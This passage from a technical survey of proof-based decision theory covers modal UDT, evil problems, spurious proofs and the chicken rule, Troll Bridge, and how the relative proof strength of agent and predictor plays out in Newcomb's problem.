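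With proof strength 2, the order no longer matters. PA+2 proves b because b is true at every world from 2 onwards, so it also proves that action 2 wins.

### Why the optimality theorem survives

The theorem states that every fair problem has a sufficient proof strength, and this holds for the evil problem too. The formula for b has boxes nested two deep, so the theorem guarantees that strength 2 is enough.

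Raising the strength of modal UDT does not solve this permanently, because each stronger agent has its own evil problem. If modal UDT searches in PA+n and tries action 1 first, the calculation in the victim's table shifts up by n worlds. The victim takes action 1 at every world except n+1 and again gets the second-best outcome. Describing this behaviour takes boxes nested n+2 deep, and modal UDT with strength n+2 wins that problem.

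In both evil problems and the consistency bets, the true map from actions to outcomes is trivial. In the evil problem for the PA-based agent, action 2 leads to the best outcome and action 1 to the second-best. If the universe's formula were simply u ↔ ¬a, the agent would find the proof and take action 2. It loses because the evil problem's formula expresses this map through a statement about the agent itself that PA cannot settle.

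Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* tried to solve the problem using small differences between copies. A version of TDT that can prove that its choice is not linked to the simulated agent's can take both boxes. One commenter objected that each version would still have a matching problem, in which the predictor simulates exactly that version, and that versions that separate themselves in this way might cooperate only with exact copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another commenter replied with an example of two TDT agents, Alice and Bob, whose code is identical except for a comment giving the agent's name. If the predictor reveals that she simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulated agent and take both boxes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each sees that the other has the same code with a different comment, so their situations are the same and they can still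 cooperate. The matching problem remains, because a predictor can simulate Bob instead.

Modal agents cannot use the trick. A comment in the code does not change the formulas that describe the agent, so Alice and Bob provably take the same action and get the same outcome.

### Hidden randomness and longer thinking

In the comments on Fallenstein's construction, Christiano objected that the problem disappears if the agent can randomize in a way the universe has no access to. If the victim flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the prize goes to any agent whose action differs from the one selected by a separate simulated flip, the victim wins half the time, and so does every rival. He therefore still found it somewhat plausible that an optimal decision theory exists, though making the idea precise would take work.

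A reply pointed out that drnickbone's original post already covers this case. In it, a predictor with ten boxes runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if several tie. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 10%, so the TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of the prize, and it reaches 10% only by choosing uniformly at random. All the boxes then tie, so a rival who works out that the prize is in box 1 wins every time. With N boxes the TDT agent's chance is at most 1/N, so the predictor can make it as small as she likes by adding boxes.

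This defeats randomization only because the predictor breaks ties predictably. If she chose at random among the tied boxes, an agent that picked a box uniformly at random would win 10% of the time, and no other agent could do better. Agents written as closed modal formulas do not randomize, so neither the objection nor the reply affects Fallenstein's result about them.

Christiano's other objection was that a rival can win just by thinking longer, like the causal decision theorist with an extra year. In one problem discussed in the comments, the causal decision theorist must know what the updateless agent decides before it makes its own decision, so it has to compute strictly more. The updateless agent could do equally well if it were told what its rival decides. Christiano therefore asked only that, in any fair problem, an updateless agent do at least as well as a competitor whose output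 it knows.

Modal UDT's results fit this diagnosis quite well. PA cannot prove that action 2 wins the evil problem, but PA+2 can, and the extra axiom is all the agent needs. The constant agent that always takes action 2 does no reasoning, but whoever picked it for this problem had to know the answer or guess correctly.

Another comment in the same exchange shows that knowing a rival's action is not always enough to match the rival's payoff. An updateless agent is told that a causal decision theorist two-boxes. The predictor then fills box B with probability p, the probability that an updateless agent one-boxes after hearing this. The updateless agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1−p), which is highest at p = 1, so it should one-box and get $1,000,000. The causal decision theorist then gets $1,001,000. If the updateless agent two-boxed as well, p would be zero and it would get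 only $1,000.

Nothing here contradicts Christiano's theorem about predictable rivals, because the theorem requires the agent to prove the rival's payoff as well as her action. If modal UDT were given an axiom stating that two-boxers get $1,001,000, and the predictor simulated the version with this axiom, the axiom would be false. That version would use the axiom to prove that two-boxing yields the top payoff, so it would two-box and box B would be empty.

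A variation in the comments on drnickbone's post shows that the agent who earns more may not be the one who chooses better. The predictor flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal decision theorist, and fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. TDT agents one-box and average $500,000. Causal decision theorists two-box and average $501,000 (the comment mistakenly gives $500,500). Yet if we hold the other theory's choice fixed, each theory's followers average $499,000 more by one-boxing than by two-boxing. Another commenter concluded that the causal decision theorist makes a stupid mistake that happens to cost it less than it costs the TDT agent.

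So losing to a rival in a fair problem doesn't prove that an agent decided badly. But these problems do show that no single fixed agent can match every other agent in every fair problem. drnickbone also asked whether agents are more likely to meet problems like Newcomb's than problems like these, and one commenter replied that this was a better question than whether the problems are fair. The formal work doesn't address which kind agents are more likely to meet.

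### Two universes that no agent wins together

Each evil problem has a particular victim. LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two problems that do not mention any particular decision theory and that no modal decision theory can win together. There are two actions, a and ¬a, and a prize. The universes are:

- Universe 1 pays the prize if PA proves that the agent takes action a, so u ↔ □a.
- Universe 2 pays the prize if PA proves that the agent takes action ¬a, so u ↔ □¬a.

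Each universe is easy to win on its own. PA proves that the agent that always takes action a does so, and this agent wins universe 1. The agent that always takes ¬a wins universe 2.

The chain of worlds gives a short proof that no modal decision theory wins both universes. At world 0, every boxed formula is true. In the definition of a modal decision theory, the universe appears only inside boxes, so the theory's action at world 0 cannot depend on which universe it is in. If it takes action a there, then □¬a is false at every later world, and it loses universe 2. If it takes action ¬a there, then □a is false at every later world, and it loses universe 1.

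LaVictoire's version of the proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Let a₁ and a₂ state that the agent takes action a in universe 1 and universe 2. If PA is inconsistent, all the agent's searches succeed in both universes. PA can prove this, so it proves □⊥ → (a₁ ↔ a₂). To win both prizes, the agent needs PA to prove a₁ and ¬a₂, but then PA would also prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency.

Modal UDT that searches in PA and tries action a first wins universe 1. Its first search there is for a → □a, which succeeds at every world, so PA proves that the agent takes action a. Universe 2 goes less well:

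| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(a → □¬a): take a | true | true | false | false |
| □(¬a → □¬a): take ¬a | true | true | true | false |
| □(a → ¬□¬a): take a | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬a → ¬□¬a): take ¬a | true | true | true | true |
| Action | a | a | ¬a | ¬a |
| Prize | yes | no | no | no |

The agent takes ¬a, the same action as the constant agent that wins, but gets nothing because universe 2 gives a reward only if PA proves that the agent takes ¬a. PA+2 proves this, but PA does not. If the agent tries ¬a first, the roles of the two universes are swapped and it loses in universe 1 instead.

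Adding axioms cannot fix this. However strong the agent's proof system is, all its searches succeed at world 0, so it takes the action it tries first and loses in the universe that requires a proof of the other action. A single unfair problem is therefore enough to break the optimality guarantee for a given search order, but defeating every modal decision theory requires the pair.

### If the predictor uses a stronger theory

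A commenter asked whether the result still holds if the universes search for proofs in PA+100 instead of PA, and concluded that it does not. The proposed winner was an agent that takes one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The idea is that PA+100 can prove what the agent does after a failed search in PA, because it can prove that PA is consistent.

This doesn't work for the pair as LaVictoire defined it. If the universes search in PA+M, worlds below M don't affect the search, so at worlds 0 to M it succeeds whatever the agent does, and both universes pay the prize. The agent's action at world M depends only on what the universe does at lower worlds, where the two universes behave identically, so the agent takes the same action at world M in both. But winning universe 1 requires a at world M and winning universe 2 requires ¬a there, so the agent still loses one of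 them.

The commenter's agent works if something else distinguishes the universes. Suppose universe 2 also pays one cent whatever the agent does, and universe 1 never pays it. Let the agent take action a if PA proves that it will not receive the cent, and ¬a otherwise. In universe 1, PA proves that the agent will not receive the cent, so the agent provably takes a. In universe 2, the search fails if PA is consistent, so PA+1 proves that the agent takes ¬a. If both predictors search in PA+1, the agent wins both prizes. If they search in PA instead, the cent makes no difference, because the agent's searches all succeed at world 0 in both universes.

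### Running the agent and predicting it

LaVictoire distinguished universes that run the agent from universes that predict it by proof. The optimality theorem covers the first kind, but its guarantee fails once the action appears inside a box, even in formulas as short as □a and □¬a.

For two actions, one can show that this line coincides with fairness. In a fair problem, GL proves (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)) for each outcome formula P. Substituting ⊤ and then ⊥ for b gives

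P(a) ↔ (a ∧ P(⊤)) ∨ (¬a ∧ P(⊥)).

On the right-hand side, a appears only outside boxes, so every fair problem is provably equivalent to one that runs the agent and looks up the outcome. P(⊤) and P(⊥) may still be hard to evaluate, as they are in an evil problem.

LaVictoire disliked the name "modal UDT" because the agent fails to do what the philosophical idea of an updateless agent seems to require. An updateless agent facing a predictor is supposed to choose the policy that leads to the best outcome when the predictor predicts it. In universe 2 that policy is to provably take ¬a, which modal UDT cannot do if action a comes first in its list.

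## Spurious proofs and the five-and-ten problem

Every loss so far involved a predictor, a simulated agent or a bet on consistency, but an agent that acts on proofs about itself can also lose without any of these. For example, some proof-searching agents choose a $5 bill over a $10 bill, even when their payoff is exactly the amount they take.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 reasons its way to taking the $5. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, gives the bad reasoning: I always go for more money, so if I choose the $5, then $5 must be more than $10, and therefore I should choose it. Formal agents make a related mistake. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, it also proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because an implication with a false first half is true. A proof is spurious if it works only because the agent does not take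 the action. An agent that acts on this proof does not take the $10, which makes the implication true. *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes the results of such proofs as low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling.

### How the proof makes itself true

It may seem that the agent would first need some reason to think it will take the $5. Löb's theorem removes this need. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that goes through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. For each action, it records the first payoff that PA proves to follow, and then it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose that it tries the payoff 0 first for the $10 bill and the payoff 5 first for the $5 bill. Let f mean that the agent takes the $5. PA can reason as follows:

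1. The agent records 5 for the $5 bill, because the universe's code shows that taking it pays 5.
2. If PA proves f, it proves that the agent does not take the $10, and hence that taking the $10 pays 0.
3. The agent then records 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5. So □f → f.
4. By Löb's theorem, f.

If PA does not prove f, the agent records 10 for the $10 bill and takes it. The formula f ↔ □f therefore describes the agent's whole behaviour, which makes f Henkin's sentence. PA proves f, so the agent takes the $5.

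Line 3 depends on the search order. PA must be able to prove that the agent will find the proof of payoff 0 before any proof of payoff 10. If the agent first looks for a proof that taking the $10 bill gives payoff 10, it finds one at once and takes the bill.

An agent with no search order of its own can make the same mistake if something else supplies the proofs. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, published in March 2012, gives an example and credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The agent checks a proof it is given and, if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. Action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10. Let X be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5", and let a program search for a proof of X and hand it to the agent. If X is provable, the agent receives the proof and takes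 action 1. X is then true, because its second half concerns only actions the agent does not take. PA therefore proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, X itself, so the agent receives a valid proof of X and takes the $5.

Slepnev's proof searcher is malicious, but a badly designed one could do the same by accident. If the universe runs a long computation before paying the $10, the genuine proof that the $10 is better gets longer, while the spurious proof need not cover that part of the code. A searcher biased toward short proofs may then find the spurious one first. *Pitfalls with proofs* returns to agents of this kind and states what the agent does when someone presents it with the spurious proof.

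### The chicken rule

The 2011 agent uses the chicken rule to avoid the problem. If it can prove that it does not take an action, it takes that action. Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011, and stated it in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

The earlier argument for Newcomb's problem extends to every fair problem. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in PA+n, where n is at least the depth of the problem's formulas. As before, the rule and the soundness of PA+n ensure that PA+n never proves that the agent avoids an action, and so never proves two different outcomes for the same action. Because the problem is fair and n is large enough, PA+n proves the true outcome of each action. The agent therefore finds only the true outcome of each action and takes the best action. For the $5 and $10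 bills, n = 0 is enough.

The rule keeps the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge and doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, so that a brain scan can show which bill it will take. If the agent could use such a scan in its proofs, and the scan showed that it would take the $10, the rule would make it take the $5. The rule also has no good counterpart yet for agents that use probabilities. According to Benson-Tilsen, an agent that takes any action to which it assigns probability zero might only force the probabilities of such actions to be infinitesimal.

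### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but the optimality theorem already shows that it does best in any fair problem if its proof system is strong enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give a more direct reason why spurious proofs do not hurt it. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, PA also proves that this action leads to every outcome, including the best one. Modal UDT searches for proofs about the best outcome first, so its search stops in the first round. By soundness, the agent gets the best outcome.

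So either modal UDT gets the best outcome on its list, or there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take. In the second case, by the argument for the chicken rule, a strong enough agent in a fair problem finds only the true outcomes.

Slepnev at first claimed that his modal version made spurious implications unprovable. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, corrected this using the example of the $5 and $10 bills. If modal UDT tries the $10 first, PA proves that it takes the $10. PA therefore also proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $10. This spurious proof does no harm because the agent already gets the best outcome. Demski instead claimed that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. Slepnev's post now says only that spurious implications never lead to a worse result.

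An agent that considers the $5 first has the same formula as the agent that considers two-boxing first, a ↔ ¬□a. Here a means that the agent takes the $10. The agent does take it, but PA does not prove that it will, so there is no spurious proof.

This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein also use the search to advise another agent that always takes the action Low. The actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent does not take Med, so it also proves that if the agent takes Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med. In the longer version of the paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to say what would happen if it chose High. Modal UDT's choice determines whether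 a statement about its own action is true, but it has no such control over the rock.

### Why an optimal agent must play chicken

Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent could do without the chicken rule. The 2014 paper answers this for agents that search through payoffs in a known order. The only order that guarantees the best result is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If there is no highest payoff, the agent must first check whether PA proves that an action yields a symbolic payoff above all numbers. This check amounts to the chicken rule, because PA can prove such a statement only by proving that the agent does not take the action.

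A later theorem of Benson-Tilsen's covers any method of choosing, under these assumptions:

- The agent learns about the universe only by asking whether PA proves "if I take action a, the payoff is u".
- For every action, PA proves at least one such implication.
- The agent halts on every pattern of answers that this allows.
- Payoffs are natural numbers, with no upper limit.

For each action, PA then proves either exactly one payoff or every payoff. It proves every payoff when it proves that the agent does not take the action.

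We can calculate what such an agent does by running it several times. In the first run, we give it the answers it would get if PA ruled out every action. After each run, we replace the answers about the action it took with that action's single payoff. We stop when the agent takes an action for the second time. Benson-Tilsen proves with Löb's theorem that the agent really takes this action.

When the agent and universe are written as modal formulas, the agent's action can be calculated world by world along the chain. At world 0, PA rules out every action. At each later world, it rules out exactly the actions that the agent has not taken at any lower world. Once the agent repeats an action, the set of ruled-out actions stops changing, and so does the agent's action.

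Suppose that an agent repeats an action before it has taken every available one. Some action b has not come up, so its payoff has not affected the calculation. If we change the universe so that b has the highest payoff, the agent will still not take it. An agent that does best in all simple universes, which merely look up each action's payoff in a table, must therefore play chicken with every action, taking each one once while PA seems to rule it out. Afterwards the agent sees one payoff for each action, and it must pick the action with the highest. The order in which it plays chicken can depend only on the payoffs it has already seen.

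When PA rules out both actions, the agent records 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, and wrongly takes the $5. It makes the same choice with the true payoff for the $5 in place, and would do so even if the other bill were worth a million dollars.

The theorem does not imply that every good agent plays chicken. Modal UDT makes the best choice between the two bills even when it tries the $10 first, in which case it takes the $10 at every world and never plays chicken with the $5. This is consistent with the theorem because modal UDT has a finite list of outcomes. When it gets the best one, no change to the universe can make another action lead to a better outcome.

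An agent could also search for proofs about what other programs would get. Benson-Tilsen grants that this would evaluate actions correctly when the payoff depends only on the action, but sets it aside to study agents that can recognize copies of themselves. He also concedes that the halting assumption may be too strong, since an agent might fail to halt only on oracle answers it never receives. The requirement that PA prove a payoff for every action excludes many problems with several agents. If another agent also has a provability oracle, PA cannot prove that this oracle will not answer yes to everything.

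### A problem in which playing chicken misleads the agent

The chicken rule and best-first search prevent PA from proving that the agent avoids an action, except where this does no harm. Fallenstein constructed a problem in which this is not enough. There are two actions and three outcomes:

- Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome.
- Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1. In that case it leads to the worst.

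If a means that the agent takes action 1, the formulas are a ∧ ¬□¬a for the best outcome, ¬a for the middle one and a ∧ □¬a for the worst. (Copies of Fallenstein's post print the same formula for the best and the worst outcome, which is a misprint.)

If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent avoids an action that the agent in fact takes. So every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, including the agent that always takes it. But modal UDT searching in PA takes action 2:

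| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(a → ¬□¬a): action 1 gives the best, so take it | true | false | false |
| □a: action 2 gives the best, so take it | true | true | false |
| □¬a: action 1 gives the middle, so take it | true | false | false |
| □⊤: action 2 gives the middle, so take it | true | true | true |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome | worst | middle | middle |

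Fallenstein's proof does not use the table. Let C be a → □¬a, the statement that if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that the agent does not take action 1.

1. Suppose □C. Then PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. The search always stops by the time it checks whether action 2 leads to the middle outcome. So the agent must have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best or the middle outcome.
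3. PA has then proved two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves ¬a.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

If the agent took action 1, C would imply that PA proves it does not, which is impossible if PA is sound. So the agent takes action 2.

The chain also shows why no other search order helps this agent. At the lowest world where it takes action 1, □¬a is true because the agent takes action 2 at every world below, so action 1 gives the worst outcome. At higher worlds, no search in PA can find a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome. If the agent tries action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at world 1, again with the worst outcome, and settles on action 2.

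The agent judges action 1 by the worlds where it takes action 1. Playing chicken guarantees that such a world exists, but at that world PA "proves" that the agent does not take action 1. This "proof" doesn't affect the payoff in most problems, but it does here.

### Whether a stronger proof system helps

Fallenstein's post makes two conflicting remarks about stronger systems. It first says that modal UDT takes action 2 even if its proof system is stronger than PA. Later it says that the proof works only for PA. The calculation for an agent that searches in PA+1, with the universe unchanged, gives this:

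| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action if it tries action 1 first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | worst | best | best | best |
| Action if it tries action 2 first | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | middle | middle | worst | middle |

The agent in Fallenstein's post tries action 1 first. With PA+1 or any stronger theory in the sequence, it takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, so the later remark is right about this agent and the earlier one is wrong. A search in PA+1 ignores world 0, so the bad result there does not affect it.

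If the agent tries action 2 first, the earlier remark holds for every PA+n. Such an agent, searching for proofs in PA+n, takes action 2 at worlds 0 to n, action 1 at world n+1, where it gets the worst outcome, and action 2 at every later world.

Fallenstein's proof fails at line 3 for PA+1. Two conflicting proofs in PA+1 show only that PA+1 proves ¬a, but the universe gives the worst outcome when PA proves ¬a. Fallenstein notes that one can adapt the problem to a stronger agent. If the universe also searches in PA+n, the first table shifts up by n worlds and the agent takes action 2 again.

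Fallenstein suspected that the problem was not fair but had not checked, and the suspicion is correct. An agent that always takes action 1 and an agent that takes it if PA is consistent both take action 1 at world 1, but there the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst. GL therefore cannot prove that the action determines the outcome. Yet if PA is sound, the action does determine the outcome for every modal agent. The problem fails the definition of fairness only because GL cannot prove this fact, so the optimality theorem does not apply.

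### What to compare the agent with

The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents in the same problem. By this standard, modal UDT does badly in the modified five-and-ten problem, because the agent that always takes action 1 gets more. Fallenstein contrasts this comparison with asking what the same agent would have got if it had acted differently.

The two standards disagree about the evil problems, where other agents do better than the victim. If the victim had acted differently, its copy in the problem would have too, and the victim would still have received the second-best outcome. The standard that asks about the same agent therefore seems more lenient and, in this case, more reasonable.

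To make the question precise, Fallenstein used PA again and counted an outcome as one that would have followed from an action if PA proves that the action leads to it. If PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, modal UDT always does best by this standard. If PA does not, that is a warning that modal UDT may do worse. For example, in the bet on the consistency of PA, modal UDT loses if it tries action 1 first, but PA proves no outcome for action 1, so there was no reason to expect modal UDT to do well.

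In the modified five-and-ten problem, PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome and that action 1 leads to the worst, and it proves no other outcome for either. If actions are judged by the outcomes PA proves for them, modal UDT made the best choice by taking action 2. Fallenstein took this as evidence that something is wrong with this standard as well as with the agent, since action 1 intuitively leads to the best outcome.

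That seems right, because a standard that relies on the same implications as the agent cannot reveal a mistake in them. The standard is also fragile. If modal UDT tries action 1 first, PA+1 proves that it does not take action 1, so an observer who reasons in PA+1 can prove every outcome for that action and gets no verdict. These are objections to using PA to answer the question, which may still have a better answer. Comparing agents with each other avoids the mistake here, but it means blaming the victim of an evil problem for an outcome that the victim could not have improved.

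*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* attributes the mistake to reasoning from an effect back to its cause. In its bet on the consistency of PA, the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that this pays 10, but PA proves that it pays 0. The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1 and infers that the agent's search for a proof must have succeeded. In a causal model, one avoids this by setting the action directly and cutting its links to its causes. Logic has no accepted counterpart to this operation.

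The conjecture in the title came from Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, who had hoped that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. The post gives a version of the problem where this fails. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows logarithmically with n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post had suggested a similar test, which rejects an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system to lengthen some proofs could defeat such a test.

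### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) gives this problem a story and new payoffs. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying has utility 0 and crossing has utility 10, but if PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing has utility −10. Demski credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat and, with less certainty, credits the story to Benson-Tilsen.

The argument against crossing again uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, but the agent crosses anyway. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 0 or 10. Then PA has proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent provably takes, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays.

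*Troll Bridge* locates the paradox in the agent's reason for refusing to cross, rather than in the refusal itself. The reason amounts to the claim that if the agent crossed, arithmetic would be inconsistent. One reader defended this reasoning on the grounds that an agent that crosses has in effect proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and should not cross. The reply was that an agent cannot call a move insane before working out its consequences, since it might then avoid the move only because it looks insane, and the move would look insane only because the agent avoids it.

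The comments also compare the problem to Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and an evidential agent refuses to smoke even though smoking does no harm. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge.

For modal UDT, Troll Bridge is a milder problem than Fallenstein's. It is fair, because the troll's behaviour does not depend on what PA proves about the agent. The optimality theorem therefore applies, and modal UDT crosses if it searches in PA+1. Even in PA the result depends on the search order:

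| Modal UDT | Fallenstein's problem | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| In PA, trying the risky action first | takes the middle outcome | stays |
| In PA, trying the safe action first | takes the middle outcome | crosses and gets 10 |
| In PA+1, trying the risky action first | gets the best outcome | crosses and gets 10 |
| In PA+1, trying the safe action first | takes the middle outcome | crosses and gets 10 |

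If the PA-based agent tries staying first, it stays at world 0 and crosses at world 1. PA is consistent at world 1, so crossing yields 10 there and at every later world. Demski's argument does not apply to this agent, because PA doesn't prove that the agent crosses.

### Later proposals

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of the environment it reasons about, brought the five-and-ten problem to more readers. Several writers have since proposed solutions, and some have returned to the chicken rule. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (February 2023 or earlier) adds a clause that can force the agent to do something foolish, such as jumping into a lake during a walk in the park. The clause prevents the agent from dismissing "I jump into the lake" as false before it has considered what would follow. A commenter pointed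 out that the chicken rule had already done this in 2011 and that the version in provability logic no longer needs it.

*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the problem comes from using logical implication in place of a counterfactual conditional, and that a formalism that avoids this mistake is not especially hard to invent.

It is harder to avoid the mistake while still solving the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that an agent should not infer the payoff of a hypothetical choice from having made that choice. One reader agreed that this handles the five-and-ten problem, but objected that it is essentially causal decision theory and might fail on those other problems, including ones where the agent may be inside a simulation. The author replied that the proposal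 was only meant to make the simplest decisions work.

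## Predictors and agents that use proof systems of different strength

In Newcomb's problem with a proof-seeking predictor, the predictor and modal UDT both searched for proofs in PA, and the agent got at most $1,000. A stronger proof system for the predictor or the agent might improve this result, but an older puzzle suggests that an agent can lose by being too powerful for its predictor.

### Agent simulates predictor

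Gary Drescher proposed the puzzle "agent simulates predictor" in April 2010, distilling it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who cannot run the agent and relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor in full.

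An updateless agent that simulates the predictor learns what she predicted. It then treats the prediction as independent of its choice, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that took only box B for reasons she could follow would get $1,000,000.

Slepnev published a formal version on 19 May 2011. Both programs search for proofs up to a limited length, and the agent's limit is much higher. The predictor has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor needs this axiom to conclude that the agent will not find an unexpected proof and act on that instead. The agent can write out the predictor's whole search as a proof, so it proves that one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000.

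A reader asked whether the agent could prove that relying on long proofs leads to only $1,000, and then prefer a shorter proof that leads to the million. The reply was that the agent could find the long proof without harm if it then ignored it, but the existing decision rules had no way to ignore a valid proof. Slepnev agreed that a good decision theory should do this automatically and said that his did not.

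### Changing the strengths in Newcomb's problem

In the modal version of the problem, proof strength replaces proof length. The agent searches for proofs in PA+n, and the predictor fills box B if PA+m proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent has the stronger system when n is greater than m.

The calculation is the same as for equal strengths, except that a search in PA+n ignores the worlds below n. The table gives the results for an agent that tries one-boxing first:

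| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in PA+1, predictor in PA** | | | | | | |
| Action | one-box | one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box | default |
| Box B | full | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| **Agent in PA, predictor in PA+1** | | | | | | |
| Action | one-box | two-box | two-box | one-box | default | default |
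| Box B | full | full | empty | empty | empty | empty |

In both cases the agent ends up taking its default action and box B is empty. The second case matches the table for equal strengths in every world, so the predictor's extra axiom has no effect. For all n and m, box B is likewise empty, and the agent settles on its default from world n+4 or world m+3, whichever is later. It gets $1,000 if the default is two-boxing and nothing if it is one-boxing.

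The stronger agent in the table does not prove that the box is empty. The box is empty only from world 3 onwards, so PA+3 proves that it is empty but PA+1 does not. Strengthening the agent doesn't help, because this also changes the agent's behaviour, and the first world where the box is empty moves up by the same amount.

An agent that tries two-boxing first can prove what a weaker predictor will do. If PA+n were inconsistent, this agent's first search would succeed and it would two-box. PA+m can prove this, so a proof in PA+m that the agent one-boxes would yield a proof in PA+m that PA+n is consistent. If n is greater than m and PA+m is consistent, no such proof exists. PA+n proves that PA+m is consistent, and therefore that box B is empty. The agent therefore proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and two-boxes, whatever its default. This is the modal form of Drescher's problem.

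If n is at most m, an agent that tries two-boxing first will one-box and find the box empty. So within this family, the stronger agent earns $1,000 more than the weaker ones. It earns less only than agents that PA can prove will one-box, such as the constant one-boxer, which gets the million from every one of these predictors.

### An agent that can trust its predictor

The proof strength n measures only which axioms a system has, but a system can also be stronger because it can examine more proofs. LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* separates these two kinds of strength in a formal model that he credits to Slepnev and added in May 2015. The model uses PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

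In the first case, the agent searches in ZFC, but only for proofs up to a length N. The predictor searches through all proofs in PA. The agent always halts, so PA can prove what it does by writing out every step of its computation. ZFC knows this, and it also knows that anything PA proves is true. It therefore has a short proof of

a ↔ "PA proves a",

where a again means that the agent one-boxes. If N is large enough, the agent can find this proof. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

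The agent must also not find a proof that two-boxing yields the higher payoff of $1,001,000. If it did, it would two-box, PA would prove that it two-boxes, and box B would be empty. ZFC could prove all this, which would contradict the proof the agent found. So if ZFC is consistent, this search fails, as do the others that come before the search for a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent therefore one-boxes and finds box B full.

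A commenter pointed out that LaVictoire had underestimated the length of PA's proof, because just writing down the contents of the computer's memory at every step can take about N² symbols. This does not affect the first case, since the predictor there has no limit on proof length.

In the second case, the predictor instead searches in ZFC with a length limit, and the agent searches through all proofs in PA. By the same argument, applied to the predictor, PA proves which prediction she makes. If she predicts one-boxing, PA proves that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent two-boxes. If she predicts two-boxing, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, and the agent again two-boxes. ZFC has short proofs that the agent two-boxes in either case, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, and she leaves the box empty.

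The successful agent has stronger axioms than its predictor but examines fewer proofs. It trusts the predictor's system, and the predictor can check everything the agent does. A predictor in a weaker system cannot check everything done by an agent that searches all of PA+n, because that agent's action depends on some of its searches failing, and the predictor cannot prove that they fail.

### Escalating modal UDT

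The agent's own failed searches also cause a problem. When modal UDT reaches its third search, the first two have failed, but PA cannot prove that they failed, so the later searches cannot use that fact.

Escalating modal UDT is meant to fix this. It makes the same searches in the same order, but the first uses PA+1, the second PA+2, and so on. Each system can prove that the earlier ones are consistent, so a later search can use the fact that the earlier searches failed.

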